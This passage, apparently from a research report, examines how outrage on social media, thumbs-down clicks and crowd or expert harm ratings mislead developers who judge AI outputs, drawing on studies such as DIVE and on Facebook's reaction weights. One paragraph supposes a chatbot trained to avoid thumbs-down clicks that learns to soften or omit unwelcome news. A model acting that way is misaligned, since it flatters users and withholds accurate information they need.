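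In all three rounds of the study, observers rated the authors as more outraged than the authors had rated themselves. They did not overestimate happiness in the same way, so the gap is not simply due to observers choosing higher numbers. The gap was larger among observers who spent more time learning about politics on social media. Brady told Dolan that these people see many posts by very outraged users and may come to expect the same of everyone.

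Writers' ratings of their own anger are an imperfect standard. People who answer a stranger's message about their feelings may be calmer than those who ignore it, and some may play down their anger afterwards. Writers may also have sounded angrier than they felt, although Brady thinks this can't explain the whole gap. Either way, readers of an angry post are likely to infer more anger than its writer would report. A hired rater or language model that scores the intensity of complaints sees only the text, as the observers did. If the overestimate is about the same for every complaint, the scores can still rank complaints correctly, but a developer who takes them literally will overestimate users' anger.

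Misjudging individuals also led people to misjudge the group. In further experiments, the researchers built artificial Twitter feeds, some of them from tweets that observers had tended to read as more outraged than their authors were. People who saw feeds made from those tweets thought the whole network was more outraged, more ideologically extreme and more hostile to the other political side. According to Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think* (2023), they reached this view by focusing on a few especially outraged tweets. They also rated new outraged tweets as more socially appropriate for the platform. A developer who scrolls through a thread about the warfarin reply could make the same error and mistake a few furious posts for the general mood.

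Carriere (2026) reanalysed the original data in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"* and found that a processing error had duplicated some observations in the first three studies. Correcting the error did not change the conclusions. The effect on beliefs about collective outrage was also large and stable across 2,000 resamples of the data. The reanalysis makes a mistake in the calculations unlikely, but it did not test the effect on new people.

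*Amplification of emotion on social media*, Goldenberg and Willer's commentary on the 2023 study, distinguishes three layers of amplification. People express more emotion online, readers perceive more emotion than the writers felt, and readers then overestimate the emotion of the whole group. Each layer can strengthen the next, because people tend to adjust their own emotions to what they think others feel.

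### When a share count makes a post seem dangerous

Someone who sees that a post has 40,000 shares may think the threat it describes is serious. In *Moral Panics on Social Media Are Fueled by Signals of Virality*, Puryear, Vandello and Gray (2024) tested this idea in eight studies. They propose that people look to others to decide which threats to worry about, that a high share count makes a threat feel more dangerous, and that people express outrage to fight it. The threat may be real, as with climate change, or imaginary, as when American parents in the 1980s feared that Dungeons & Dragons would draw their children into Satanism.

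The first three studies used 237,230 observations from Twitter conversations about climate change, immigration and COVID-19. Widely shared tweets drew a higher proportion of outraged replies, even among tweets from similar users on the same topic in the same language. Because widely shared tweets might still have differed in ways the studies didn't measure, the researchers ran five experiments with 1,499 people, changing only the displayed numbers.

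People felt more danger and were more inclined to express outrage when the same post appeared to have gone viral, according to experiments described in *Virality on social media intensifies moral panics, according to new study* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024). The researchers compared harmful or prejudiced tweets with merely annoying ones, and invented a trend called "#dizzydogging" to test how people would react to an unfamiliar threat. The experiments recorded what people said they would do rather than what they posted.

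These results make it harder to treat shares and angry comments as separate evidence. Suppose two people post the same screenshot of a chatbot's reply, and one post spreads because a celebrity sees it. Its readers are likely to feel more danger and express more outrage, although the reply is identical. The number of independent judgments is then well below the number of angry comments. Puryear and colleagues argue that much of this outrage expresses a real feeling of danger rather than a wish to look virtuous. Even if they are right, a sincere feeling of danger is not evidence that the reply is dangerous if a share count produced the feeling.

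When a post or news story goes viral, the total amount of anger can grow even if each person's anger stays the same or falls. Daniel Effron and William Brady propose that hearing the same news repeatedly dulls people's emotions and can make them condemn a wrong less, although a competing process may operate when the news comes from several sources (abstract reproduced in *Normalizing*, Lewis 2025). The British Psychological Society's magazine, The Psychologist, describes an experiment in which people read an offensive post and the comments condemning it. When the outrage was viral, people often thought it was disproportionate and felt more sympathy for the person who wrote the post, but they condemned the post just as much.

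### More shares but no more signatures

Sharing an angry post takes a second, so a large number of shares may be weak evidence of how many people care enough to do more. In *Moral Outrage Predicts the Virality of Petitions for Change on Social Media*, Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues (2025) compared sharing with a more demanding response. They collected 1,286,442 posts on X linking to 24,785 Change.org petitions and measured outrage with the program that Brady and colleagues built in 2021.

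Petitions whose posts contained more outrage received more attention on X but no more signatures. A one-standard-deviation increase in outrage was associated with about 7% more likes and 10% more reposts. The estimated difference in signatures was zero, with a margin of error of 3 to 4% either way. Widely shared petitions tended to get more signatures, so outrage was indirectly linked to more signatures. But among petitions with equal attention on X, those with more outrage in their posts had fewer signatures, which cancelled out the indirect link.

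Other kinds of language showed nearly the opposite pattern. Petitions got 12% more signatures when their posts used more language about goals and actions, 10% more when the posts appealed more to a shared identity with words such as "we" and "us", and 16% more when they used more words about kindness and helping. None of these kinds of language was associated with more than a slight increase in sharing.

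The study was correlational and not preregistered. Outraged posts may promote different causes that fewer people support, such as punishing a particular person. Many signers may also have found the petition without using X. Signatures don't measure harm, since thousands of people can sign a petition about something that never happened. But if the pattern holds for complaints about chatbots, the number of people who share a screenshot will be a poor guide to how many would take the trouble to report the problem. A report form would give the developer fewer but more considered objections, although the extra effort would also deter some people who had been harmed.

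### Facebook's reaction weights

Facebook used anger in its ranking formula without settling what that anger meant. In 2016, it added five emoji reactions to its like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, used internal documents to reconstruct how the company weighted the reactions.

Facebook gives each post a score for each user and puts high-scoring posts near the top of that user's feed. From 2017, each emoji reaction counted as much as five likes. The company was worried that people were posting and talking to each other less, and it reasoned that someone who took the extra step of choosing an emoji had reacted more strongly than someone who clicked like. An angry reaction therefore raised a post's score as much as a loving one.

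The table applies each set of weights to an invented post with 300 likes and 200 angry reactions. A competing post with 1,000 likes and no emoji reactions would score 1,000 under every set. Real scores also depended on many other signals, including comments, which could count for much more than reactions.

| Period | Value of an angry reaction, in likes | Value of a love reaction, in likes | Score of the post with 200 angry reactions |
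|---|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 | 1,300 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 | 1,100 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 | 600 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 | 300 |

Under the first two sets of weights, the post that angered people ranks above the post with more than three times as many likes. An employee had warned early on that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on posts with political or health misinformation, toxic political content or low-quality news. An angry reaction was therefore evidence that something was wrong with a post, but the ranking formula used it to show the post to more people.

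In April 2019, Facebook introduced a way to demote posts with disproportionately many angry reactions, though its use and effects are unclear from the documents. Demotions could fail because scores had no upper limit. A few posts had scores as high as a billion, and halving such a score still left it high enough for the post to reach the top of a feed. Employees repeatedly proposed reducing the weight of the angry reaction. They also noticed that "wow" and "haha" were more common on toxic posts and misinformation, so those reactions might have served as warnings too. The company rejected a worldwide change in 2019, and one employee later wrote that it had chosen caution over distinguishing between emotions.

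When Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and they were as active on Facebook as before. The company adjusted other parts of the formula around the same time, so this change may not account for the whole improvement. Still, the result suggests that Facebook had gained little from promoting posts that made people angry.

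These internal findings are only a partial check on outcomes, because Facebook measured whether posts fell into its own categories of problem content, not whether anyone suffered a setback. Some of the categories may also overlap with anger by definition, since insults can make a post both toxic and infuriating. We also can't calculate a likelihood ratio from "much more frequent" without the underlying numbers.

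### Was anger the problem?

Critics objected that Merrill and Oremus's headline implied that Facebook had singled out anger for a reward. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticized the article for mentioning the equal weights briefly and then focusing on anger. The Cato Institute pointed out that people used the love reaction about 25 to 30 times as often as the angry one, so love had far more influence on which posts Facebook promoted.

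According to a 2020 document, users clicked "like" 63 billion times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "angry" 429 million times. At five points per reaction, "love" would have contributed 55 billion points a week and "angry" about 2.1 billion, less than 2% of the total from all three.

But Facebook ranks individual posts, and a reaction that is rare overall can be common on some of them. In the invented example, angry reactions supply 1,000 of the post's 1,300 points. The critics are right that Facebook applied one rule to all five reactions and that most of the rule's effect came from love reactions. But the rule also promoted posts that attracted anger, which were more likely to contain misinformation or abuse. Facebook's mistake was to give every reaction the same weight when they were evidence of different things.

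### What people are angry at

An angry reaction also doesn't show what the person is angry about. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, once encouraged users to click angry when they disliked something, although this led the algorithm to show them more posts like it. Many people use the reaction differently. Someone who reads an accurate report that police have beaten a protester and clicks angry is probably angry at the police and may be glad that the report exists. Facebook employees made a similar point when they argued that posts that provoke anger might be essential to protest movements against corrupt governments.

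False posts make the signal even harder to interpret. Suppose a post falsely claims that a vaccine has killed a hundred children and that its maker has hidden the deaths. A reader who believes the claim and is angry at the company clicks the same button as a reader who knows it is false and is angry at the person who posted it. Facebook found that misinformation attracts more anger, but much of that anger may have come from people who believed it, so the finding doesn't show that users were good at recognising misinformation.

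Anger on social media is often a response to offline events. Rasmussen and Petersen (2023), in *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, found that such events drove all the major shifts in political hostility on Twitter during the 2020 US election year. The most hostile and politically uniform networks magnified these events, but the events also drew in people who were not usually hostile. A sudden rise in anger may therefore be good evidence that something has happened, but it doesn't show how much damage the event did or whether the posts about it were harmful. The anger may also depend on political loyalties, since an event that outrages one camp can please another.

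Thumbs-down clicks on a chatbot are less ambiguous because each one rates a particular reply. But a passenger who asks an airline's chatbot for a refund and is correctly told that the ticket doesn't allow one may click thumbs-down because of the airline's policy. A patient may do the same after an accurate answer about a poor prognosis. A chatbot trained to avoid these clicks may learn to soften bad news or leave it out. The developer would then be suppressing accurate replies because they drew anger, the reverse of Facebook's mistake of promoting posts for that reason.

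People angry about a screenshot of a chatbot's reply may object to the reply, the company, the user who asked the question or the existence of chatbots. A developer could have someone read a random sample of the angry posts, record the target of each and count only those that criticise the reply. The developer could also ask users who press thumbs-down whether the answer was wrong or merely unwelcome. That question would help with the refund and the prognosis, but not with a false answer that users believe. If a chatbot persuaded someone that a safe vaccine was deadly, that person would report being angry at the manufacturer and satisfied with the chatbot.

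## Rating studies: whether harm ratings rise with severity

Developers can avoid much of the copying that happens on social media by hiring people to rate outputs in private. Each rater reads a prompt and the model's output, then scores how harmful the output is, often from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Some projects ask for two judgments. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several Asian countries, raters mark each reply as safe, unsafe or unsure and rate the severity of any violation on a five-point scale. Developers then usually average a few raters' scores or take the majority rating.

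In the punitive damages experiment, outrage did not increase when the injury was more serious. A harm scale might do better because raters judge harm directly. But it is useful only if raters give higher scores to more harmful outputs, and averaging their scores makes sense only if a 4 from one person means about the same as a 4 from another.

### The DIVE data set

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVE, a data set built to study how harm ratings vary between raters. It contains 1,000 images from a contest in which people tried to make image generators produce unsafe pictures from innocent-looking prompts. Of these, 450 concern bias, 300 are sexually explicit and 250 are violent. Five raters trained in safety policy had already judged each image. The researchers favoured images on which these raters disagreed with each other or with the contestant, so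 DIVE contains far more borderline cases than ordinary use would produce.

The 637 new raters lived in the United States or Britain. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic categories (Black, White, South Asian, East Asian and Latino). This balance prevents one large group from dominating the average. Each person rated about 50 images, and each image received about 32 ratings, or only about one per group, so a "group" score for an image is often one person's opinion. Agreement among all raters was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

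Raters answered two questions about each image: how harmful or offensive they found it, and how harmful or offensive other people would find it. The researchers call these ratings "harm to self" and "harm to others."

| Raters | Mean harm to self (0–4) | Mean harm to others (0–4) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.39 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 | 0.25 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 | 0.38 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 | 0.15 |
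| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 | 0.32 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 | 0.33 |
| Latino | 0.90 | 1.32 | 0.42 |

Every group expected other people to find the images more harmful than they did themselves. Groups also differed less when they judged on behalf of others. The gap between Black and White raters, for example, fell from 0.43 to 0.20 points. Even the larger differences between groups were modest compared with the variation within each group. The chance that a woman's personal score would be higher than a man's was about 55%, where 50% would mean no difference.

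To check whether raters were reacting to pictures of people like themselves, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, removed 350 sexual or gender-related images and again compared the self–other gaps of women and men. The difference between the two groups barely changed. The difference between White and non-White raters also barely changed when the researchers removed 200 images about race or nationality. Wang and colleagues also point out that raters were not told who the "others" were, so one person may have imagined the general public and another a relative.

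The wording of both questions limits what the scores can show, because someone can truthfully call a tasteless picture very offensive even if it harms nobody. The researchers therefore still need a way to check the scores against severity.

### Measuring whether scores rise with severity

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for testing whether harm ratings rise with severity. It starts with a reference that divides images into safe and unsafe. One version of the reference uses the trained raters' labels. The other uses the scores of crowd raters outside the group under study and counts an image as unsafe if its score reaches a cutoff. The researchers try cutoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and average the results.

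They then ask whether each step up a group's scale means an image is more likely to be unsafe according to the reference. The table shows two invented groups.

| Score given by the group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: share of these images the reference calls unsafe | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Group B: share of these images the reference calls unsafe | 10% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 80% |

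In group A, each extra point is stronger evidence that an image is unsafe, while in group B a 3 is no stronger evidence than a 1. The method measures this with a number called monotonic precision area. For each score, it compares the share of unsafe images with the highest share reached at or below each lower score, and adds up the differences. For a score of 2 in group A, this gives (0.4 − 0.1) + (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.5. The total across all scores is 3.6 for group A and 2.8 for group B. Dividing by 6, the highest possible total on this scale, gives 0.60 and 0.47.

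The other measure, weighted recall area, is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Ties count as failures, so a group that chose uniformly at random among the five scores would get 0.40.

A group of raters can do well on one measure and badly on the other. When Mishra and colleagues applied the method to DIVE with the trained raters as the reference, Latino and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision but separated safe images from unsafe ones about as well as other groups did. For sexual images, monotonic precision was 0.34 and weighted recall was 0.62 for Latino raters, compared with 0.45 and 0.64 for White raters. A developer could therefore use Latino raters' scores to sort images into safe and unsafe almost as well as White raters' scores, but should rely less on the difference between a 2 and a 3.

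Monotonic precision varied more by type of violation than by ethnic group. Across the five groups, it ranged from 0.34 to 0.45 for sexual images, 0.25 to 0.31 for violent images, and 0.18 to 0.21 for bias. Scores rose with the severity that trained raters assigned, but only slightly for bias.

The choice of reference affected which groups seemed least responsive. Black raters had the lowest figures on both measures when the reference was the rest of the crowd, but not when trained raters supplied the labels. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd may overlook harms that Black raters notice and the written guidelines cover. A low figure can therefore mean that a group notices harms that the reference labels leave out.

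This makes one of their recommendations risky. They propose improving the data by choosing the most responsive raters from every group, and they warn developers not to use the measures to exclude whole groups. But a developer who keeps only the Black raters who agree most with the crowd will lose the raters who could have corrected the crowd's ratings.

The method also uses the probability that an image is unsafe as a stand-in for severity, but the two can differ. Trained raters might all agree that a picture of a bare breast breaks the rules but disagree about an image that encourages self-harm, even though the second could do much more damage. The method would then reward a group for scoring the first image higher.

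### One image, scored 1 and 4

One image in DIVE came from the prompt "A person with schizophrenia". Mishra and colleagues list nine groups with sharply different scores. Three gave the image a 1: Latino men aged 18–27 and South Asian men aged 18–27 and 28–43. Six gave it a 4, including Black men aged 18–27, White men aged 44 or over, and Latina women aged 18–27. The average is 3, a score no group gave, and using the most common score, 4, would hide the disagreement.

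Young men and Latino raters appear on both sides of the split, so ethnicity, gender or age alone doesn't explain it. One person's score may also be a poor guide to their group's view, as another image, from the prompt "stubbed toe nothing gory", shows. It had 35 raters from 30 groups, with two people from each of five groups. In four of those five pairs, the two people gave different scores. Two East Asian women aged 18–27, for instance, scored the toe 2 and 4. Scores still differed somewhat by gender, with women averaging 2.8 and men 2.1.

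A rater might have had any of several reasons for giving the schizophrenia image a 4:

- The image may be severely harmful, for instance because it shows people with the illness as monsters.
- The rater may use the top of the scale freely and give a 4 to anything unpleasant.
- The rater may know something the others don't. Someone whose brother has schizophrenia might recognise a stereotype that has cost him jobs.

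The score is the same in each case, but other data can help to tell these explanations apart.

### Severity, scale use and knowledge

Differences in how raters use the scale are the easiest to find, because each person rates many outputs. If one rater gives a 4 to half of the images and everyone else gives it to only a few, the developer can convert their scores into ranks. This worked well in *DisaBench* (2026), a study of disability-related harms in language models. The four raters' median harm ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99.

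Scale use probably can't explain all the differences in DIVE. If Black raters simply preferred higher numbers, their lead over White raters should have been similar on both questions, but it halved when the question was about other people. In simulations by Mishra and colleagues, shifting many of the simulated raters' scores downwards reduced weighted recall but hardly changed monotonic precision, because the order of the images stayed much the same. When raters instead gave random positive scores to all severe images, monotonic precision fell and weighted recall stayed about the same. Comparing the two measures can help separate raters who use low numbers from raters whose higher numbers carry no extra information.

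A response to severity is also easier to detect if everyone rates the same items. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harm of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle illustrated the bottom of the scale, and one about child trafficking the top. A language model had written versions of each request at different intended levels of harm. People's ratings correlated with those levels at 0.59, and people disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper part of the range.

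Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in ratings, while raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%. People gave higher harm ratings to prompts involving immediate physical danger, crime or harm to children, and lower ratings when the danger was psychological or social. Harm ratings may therefore be a better guide to severity for bad medical advice than for a chatbot that slowly isolates a lonely user.

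Traits predict ratings poorly, but individuals rate in consistent ways. When Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a hundred of a person's own ratings, it predicted that person's other ratings with an average error of about 20 points. When they showed it the crowd's average ratings instead, the error was about 25. This suggests that some of the disagreement in ordinary rating data comes from stable personal habits rather than carelessness, but those habits could reflect how people use the scale, their values or their knowledge.

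Knowledge is the hardest of the three to identify. In the same study, people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings. They may recognise threats that others miss, but they may also have become more easily alarmed. Mishra and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity. Raters aged 18–24 were the most responsive to severity, as judged by the other raters. They may have understood the slang better, since they were the most active age group on the sites the comments came from, but the study didn't measure comprehension directly.

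Raters who know more don't always give higher harm scores. Wang and colleagues describe an image involving a racial slur that every Black rater called safe and every other rater called unsafe. The Black raters may have recognised that the word was not being used with hostility, while the others reacted to the word itself. Averaging the ratings would have favoured the larger group's view, even if the smaller group understood the image better.

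Repeated ratings can therefore separate how a rater uses the scale from how they respond to severity fairly well, but they can't show whether an unusual score reflects special knowledge. To determine that, the developer needs the rater's reasons, which someone can check.

### Diverse raters and trained experts

Many developers rely on raters trained in a written safety policy instead of a diverse crowd. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) compared the two groups on the DIVE images. About 25% of the images were rated safe by most of the trained raters but unsafe by the diverse raters. The two groups disagreed most about bias, where the diverse raters objected to many stereotypes that the trained raters had accepted. But the trained raters flagged some violent images that the diverse raters considered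 safe.

Black raters agreed with the trained raters about bias more than any other ethnic group did. But they gave many high violence scores to images that the trained raters had judged safe. So no group was closest to the trained raters, or most sensitive, across all types of harm.

Automated filters missed some of the same harms as the trained raters. Rastogi and colleagues' 2025 paper reports that two safety classifiers and the trained raters all judged 51% of the images safe, and that most of these images concerned bias. All three missed many bias cases that the diverse raters caught. Adding an automated check to a team of policy-trained raters may therefore catch little of what they miss.

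These figures probably overstate how often the two kinds of rater would disagree about ordinary images, because the researchers selected disputed cases. They also used the higher of each diverse rater's two scores, so an image could count as unsafe because raters thought somebody else might mind. In an earlier data set of chatbot conversations, by contrast, the experts called more of the material unsafe than the crowd did.

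Training may not be the only cause of the difference, because the researchers had no information about the trained raters' age, gender or ethnicity. If most of them came from one background, that background may explain part of the difference. The scores also can't show which group was right about an image. Where only the diverse raters saw a stereotype, the policy may have failed to cover a real harm, or the raters may have objected to something that would never hurt anyone.

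### What the written comments added

The DIVE raters could also explain their scores, and Wang and colleagues analysed the 5,372 comments they left. Many comments showed that raters had given high scores for something other than the content the researchers had in mind.

Raters interpreted flaws in the images differently. Some treated a sleeping man's distorted face as a technical fault, while another thought the distortion was "indicative of pain". A picture of a man covered in red paint frightened people who thought it looked like blood, although the prompt said it was paint. A developer who saw only the scores might train the model to avoid pictures of sleeping men or red paint, when it would be better to train it to render faces and paint realistically.

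Raters also judged the prompt separately from the image, even though the instructions told them to focus on the image. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Two raters who agree that a prompt is racist and its image is harmless could therefore give different scores, depending on which they thought they were rating. Others seemed to score only the most obvious problem, so that nudity, for example, distracted them from a stereotype in the same image.

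The comments contained a good deal of emotion, most often fear, and many of the mentions of fear concerned images the raters had marked as not harmful. A language model classified 24% of the comments as containing moral language, compared with 7% of the prompts. Comments about care, equality or purity tended to accompany higher harm scores. The link with purity suggests that some of the high scores reflected disgust.

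Raters commented on only about one rating in six, and a third of them never commented, so the explanations come disproportionately from people with more to say. A developer could require a short reason for every score of 3 or 4, and ask separately about the prompt and the image's quality. Rating would take longer, but the high scores would be much easier to interpret.

### When the benchmark is another opinion

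A sceptic can object that none of these studies measured harm. They compared one set of opinions with another, which came from trained raters, the rest of the crowd or a language model. If both sets shared the same mistake, the scores would still rise with "severity" but would be wrong. Mishra and colleagues accept that true severity can't be observed directly and that their measures can't show why groups differ.

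Better-qualified judges don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies about mental health. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes and used the same detailed guide, but the reliability of one psychiatrist's rating of the severity of potential harm was only 0.19, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised it to 0.41. They disagreed considerably more about replies that might support suicidal thoughts than about replies on ADHD.

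Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had different standards and weren't just careless. One gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5 for making the chatbot's limits clear. That psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply recommended professional help and didn't pretend to be therapy. An average of their scores would not represent either standard.

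Some researchers conclude that the people most exposed to a harm should have more say in defining it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that involving affected communities brings benchmarks closer to the harms people experience, and that majority votes can misjudge harm to those most at risk. This argument is plausible for an insult or a degrading stereotype, because the distress of the people depicted may be part of the harm. It is less convincing for the warfarin reply, because the patients most at risk may not know that they are.

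Consistency tests are still useful, because if a group's scores don't rise with any reasonable measure of severity, a developer has no basis for treating a 4 from that group as worse than a 2. But passing such a test shows only that the raters agree with the reference. To test the ratings against harm, researchers could write chatbot replies that recommend drug combinations with different known rates of serious bleeding, and check whether raters give higher scores to the more dangerous ones. Medical records would provide the evidence of harm in that study, but no comparable records exist for most of the images in DIVE.

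## Political differences in disapproval and the test of agreement across parties

Medical records can show whether a drug combination caused bleeding, but most political disputes have no comparable record. If posts by one party's supporters draw more objections than posts by another's, the posts may be worse, or the people judging them may be biased. A raw count of objections can't show why this gap, called a partisan asymmetry, exists.

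The objection rate for a party's posts is

h × a + (1 − h) × b,

where h is the share of posts that are harmful, a is the chance that a reader objects to a harmful post, and b is the chance that a reader objects to a harmless one. One observed rate can't determine three unknown quantities. In the first chatbot example, h was 2%, a was 10% and b was 1%, so 10,000 replies drew 118 objections. Suppose 10,000 posts by party A's supporters follow the same pattern, while 10,000 by party B's supporters draw 236 objections. If readers judge both parties by the same standard, about 15% of B's posts must be harmful. But if B's posts are no worse than A's, readers need only object to 2.2% of its harmless posts instead of 1%. A slight bias can therefore look like a sevenfold difference in conduct.

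### Who the raters are

One source of bias is a politically lopsided pool of raters. For *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge comments on news videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. In a pilot without political quotas, 66% of the 117 raters were Democrats, 23% were Republicans and 11% were independents. Suppose a comment offends 30% of Democrats, 80% of Republicans and half of independents. About 44% of that pool would call it offensive, so a majority vote would label it inoffensive. In a pool with equal numbers from each group, about 53% would call it offensive, so a majority vote would label it offensive.

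The researchers required at least six raters from each group for each of the 2,310 comments in the full study. Democrats and independents agreed most, but their agreement was only 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement also varied by subject, with independents largely agreeing with Republicans about comments on abortion but hardly at all about comments on guns.

The raters also predicted what members of the other groups would find offensive. Republicans made the worst predictions. Democrats and independents predicted each other's reactions fairly well but predicted Republicans' reactions poorly, even though they largely agreed with each other about what Republicans would find offensive. A moderation team of only Democrats and independents would therefore look consistent while misjudging a large part of the public. Questions about "harm to others", like the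 one in DIVE, call for caution for the same reason, since asking Democrats to imagine how Republicans would react is a poor substitute for recruiting Republicans.

Whether liberals or conservatives disapprove more depends on the post. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated 15 social media posts. Conservatives tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist than liberals did (a correlation of −0.44), but they tended to rate harmless posts in African American English as more offensive. Raters' scores on a scale of racist beliefs predicted their ratings of anti-Black posts better than political leaning did (a correlation of −0.57). When 173 people rated a broader set of 571 posts, racist beliefs still predicted lower ratings of anti-Black posts, but political leaning was not a significant predictor. A developer who balances raters by party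 may therefore fail to balance them by racist beliefs, which better predict how they rate anti-Black posts.

These differences can carry over to models trained on raters' labels. For *Hope vs. Hate*, Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025) had one Republican, one Democrat and one independent label each of 3,750 comments about LGBTQ+ people. They then trained a separate model on each group's labels, and the three models often disagreed about new comments. Language models without this training agreed more with liberal raters. Replacing a politically unbalanced pool of raters with a language model may therefore preserve much of the imbalance.

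These studies used topics that divide Americans, so they probably overstate how much politics affects ordinary safety ratings. In the PluriHarms study, raters' traits barely predicted those ratings.

### Who spreads hostile posts

Political camps may also differ in how readily they spread hostility in public. *Liberals Engage With More Diverse Policy Topics and Toxic Content* (Chang, Druckman and colleagues, 2023) examined retweets of members of Congress between 2009 and 2019. The abstract gives the number of retweets as more than 13 million, while the data section gives 10.45 million. Liberals retweeted toxic posts from their own party's politicians 1.56 times as often as conservatives did. Toxicity was most common when politicians wrote about the other party.

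The politicians differed too, with about 15% of Democratic members' tweets counted as toxic, compared with 10% of Republican members' tweets. Liberals may have shared more toxic posts partly because their politicians wrote more of them, and the politicians may have written them because toxic posts attracted an audience. Chang and colleagues found evidence of both, so their data don't support explaining the difference by the audience alone or the posts alone.

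The toxicity scores used to measure conduct also depended on human judgments, because they came from Google's Perspective API, a program trained on people's ratings. Sap and colleagues found that its scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs. If the program underrates one kind of hostility and overrates another, it can create a false difference between the parties or hide a real one. Replacing raters with a program doesn't solve the identification problem if the program learned from raters with the same biases.

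### The perceived slant of language models

The same problem arises when people judge chatbots. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 24 language models answer questions on 30 political topics and showed Americans the answers without naming the models. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 judgments of the answers' slant. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views.

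Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. Both groups rated nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's models, which were rated statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The models of xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased output, had the second strongest. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest.

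Because many Democrats saw the slant too, Republican hostility to AI companies can't fully explain the result. But raters who noticed a slant had not necessarily found an error. One model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the US should abolish the death penalty, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. People can agree on the facts about the death penalty and still disagree about which values matter most. Hall warns that a correct answer may not seem neutral, and that people may consider an answer neutral even though it is factually incorrect.

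When the researchers told models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and of higher quality. This instruction suits questions about the death penalty, where a balanced answer can set out the strongest arguments on each side. Applying it to the question of whether a vaccine contains a tracking chip would be harmful. A developer who trained a model to minimise perceived slant on every subject might teach it to treat settled facts as matters of opinion. Hall accepts that some facts and principles may need to outweigh perceptions of slant.

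Measurements of slant also depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions. The blog post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* repeats a Washington Post test that limited answers to 30 words. Without the limit, 62% of answers contained only left-leaning arguments. Removing the rest of the standing instructions as well, such as one to write at a ninth-grade level, lowered the figure to 34%. Short answers leave little room for a second side, so the required format may cause part of the political slant that readers perceive.

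### How Community Notes scores an objection

A developer can require people who usually disagree to endorse the same objection, instead of balancing the raters. X's Community Notes is the best-known system of this kind. Volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The note is an objection to the post, and a helpful rating endorses that objection. If raters who usually disagree find the note helpful, X shows it to everyone under the post. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar requirement on Meta's platforms, where people who have disagreed about earlier notes must agree that a new one is helpful.

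The explainer *Community Notes by X* describes the core of the algorithm. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating as

overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor).

The overall mean is a baseline that applies to every rating. The rater intercept is higher for people who rate most notes generously. The two factors place raters and notes on a scale that the algorithm infers from patterns of agreement, without data on anyone's party. In the US, negative values roughly correspond to the left and positive values to the right. If a rater's factor and a note's factor have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating. The note intercept represents the support that remains after the algorithm accounts for the other terms, and a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 to appear.

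Suppose 80 raters on the left and 20 on the right rate two notes. Assume the overall mean is 0.2, no rater is unusually generous, and each rater's factor is −1 on the left and 1 on the right.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" from the left | 72 of 80 (90%) | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| "Helpful" from the right | 2 of 20 (10%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Total "helpful" ratings | 74 | 65 |
| Note factor | −0.4 | 0 |
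| Note intercept | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

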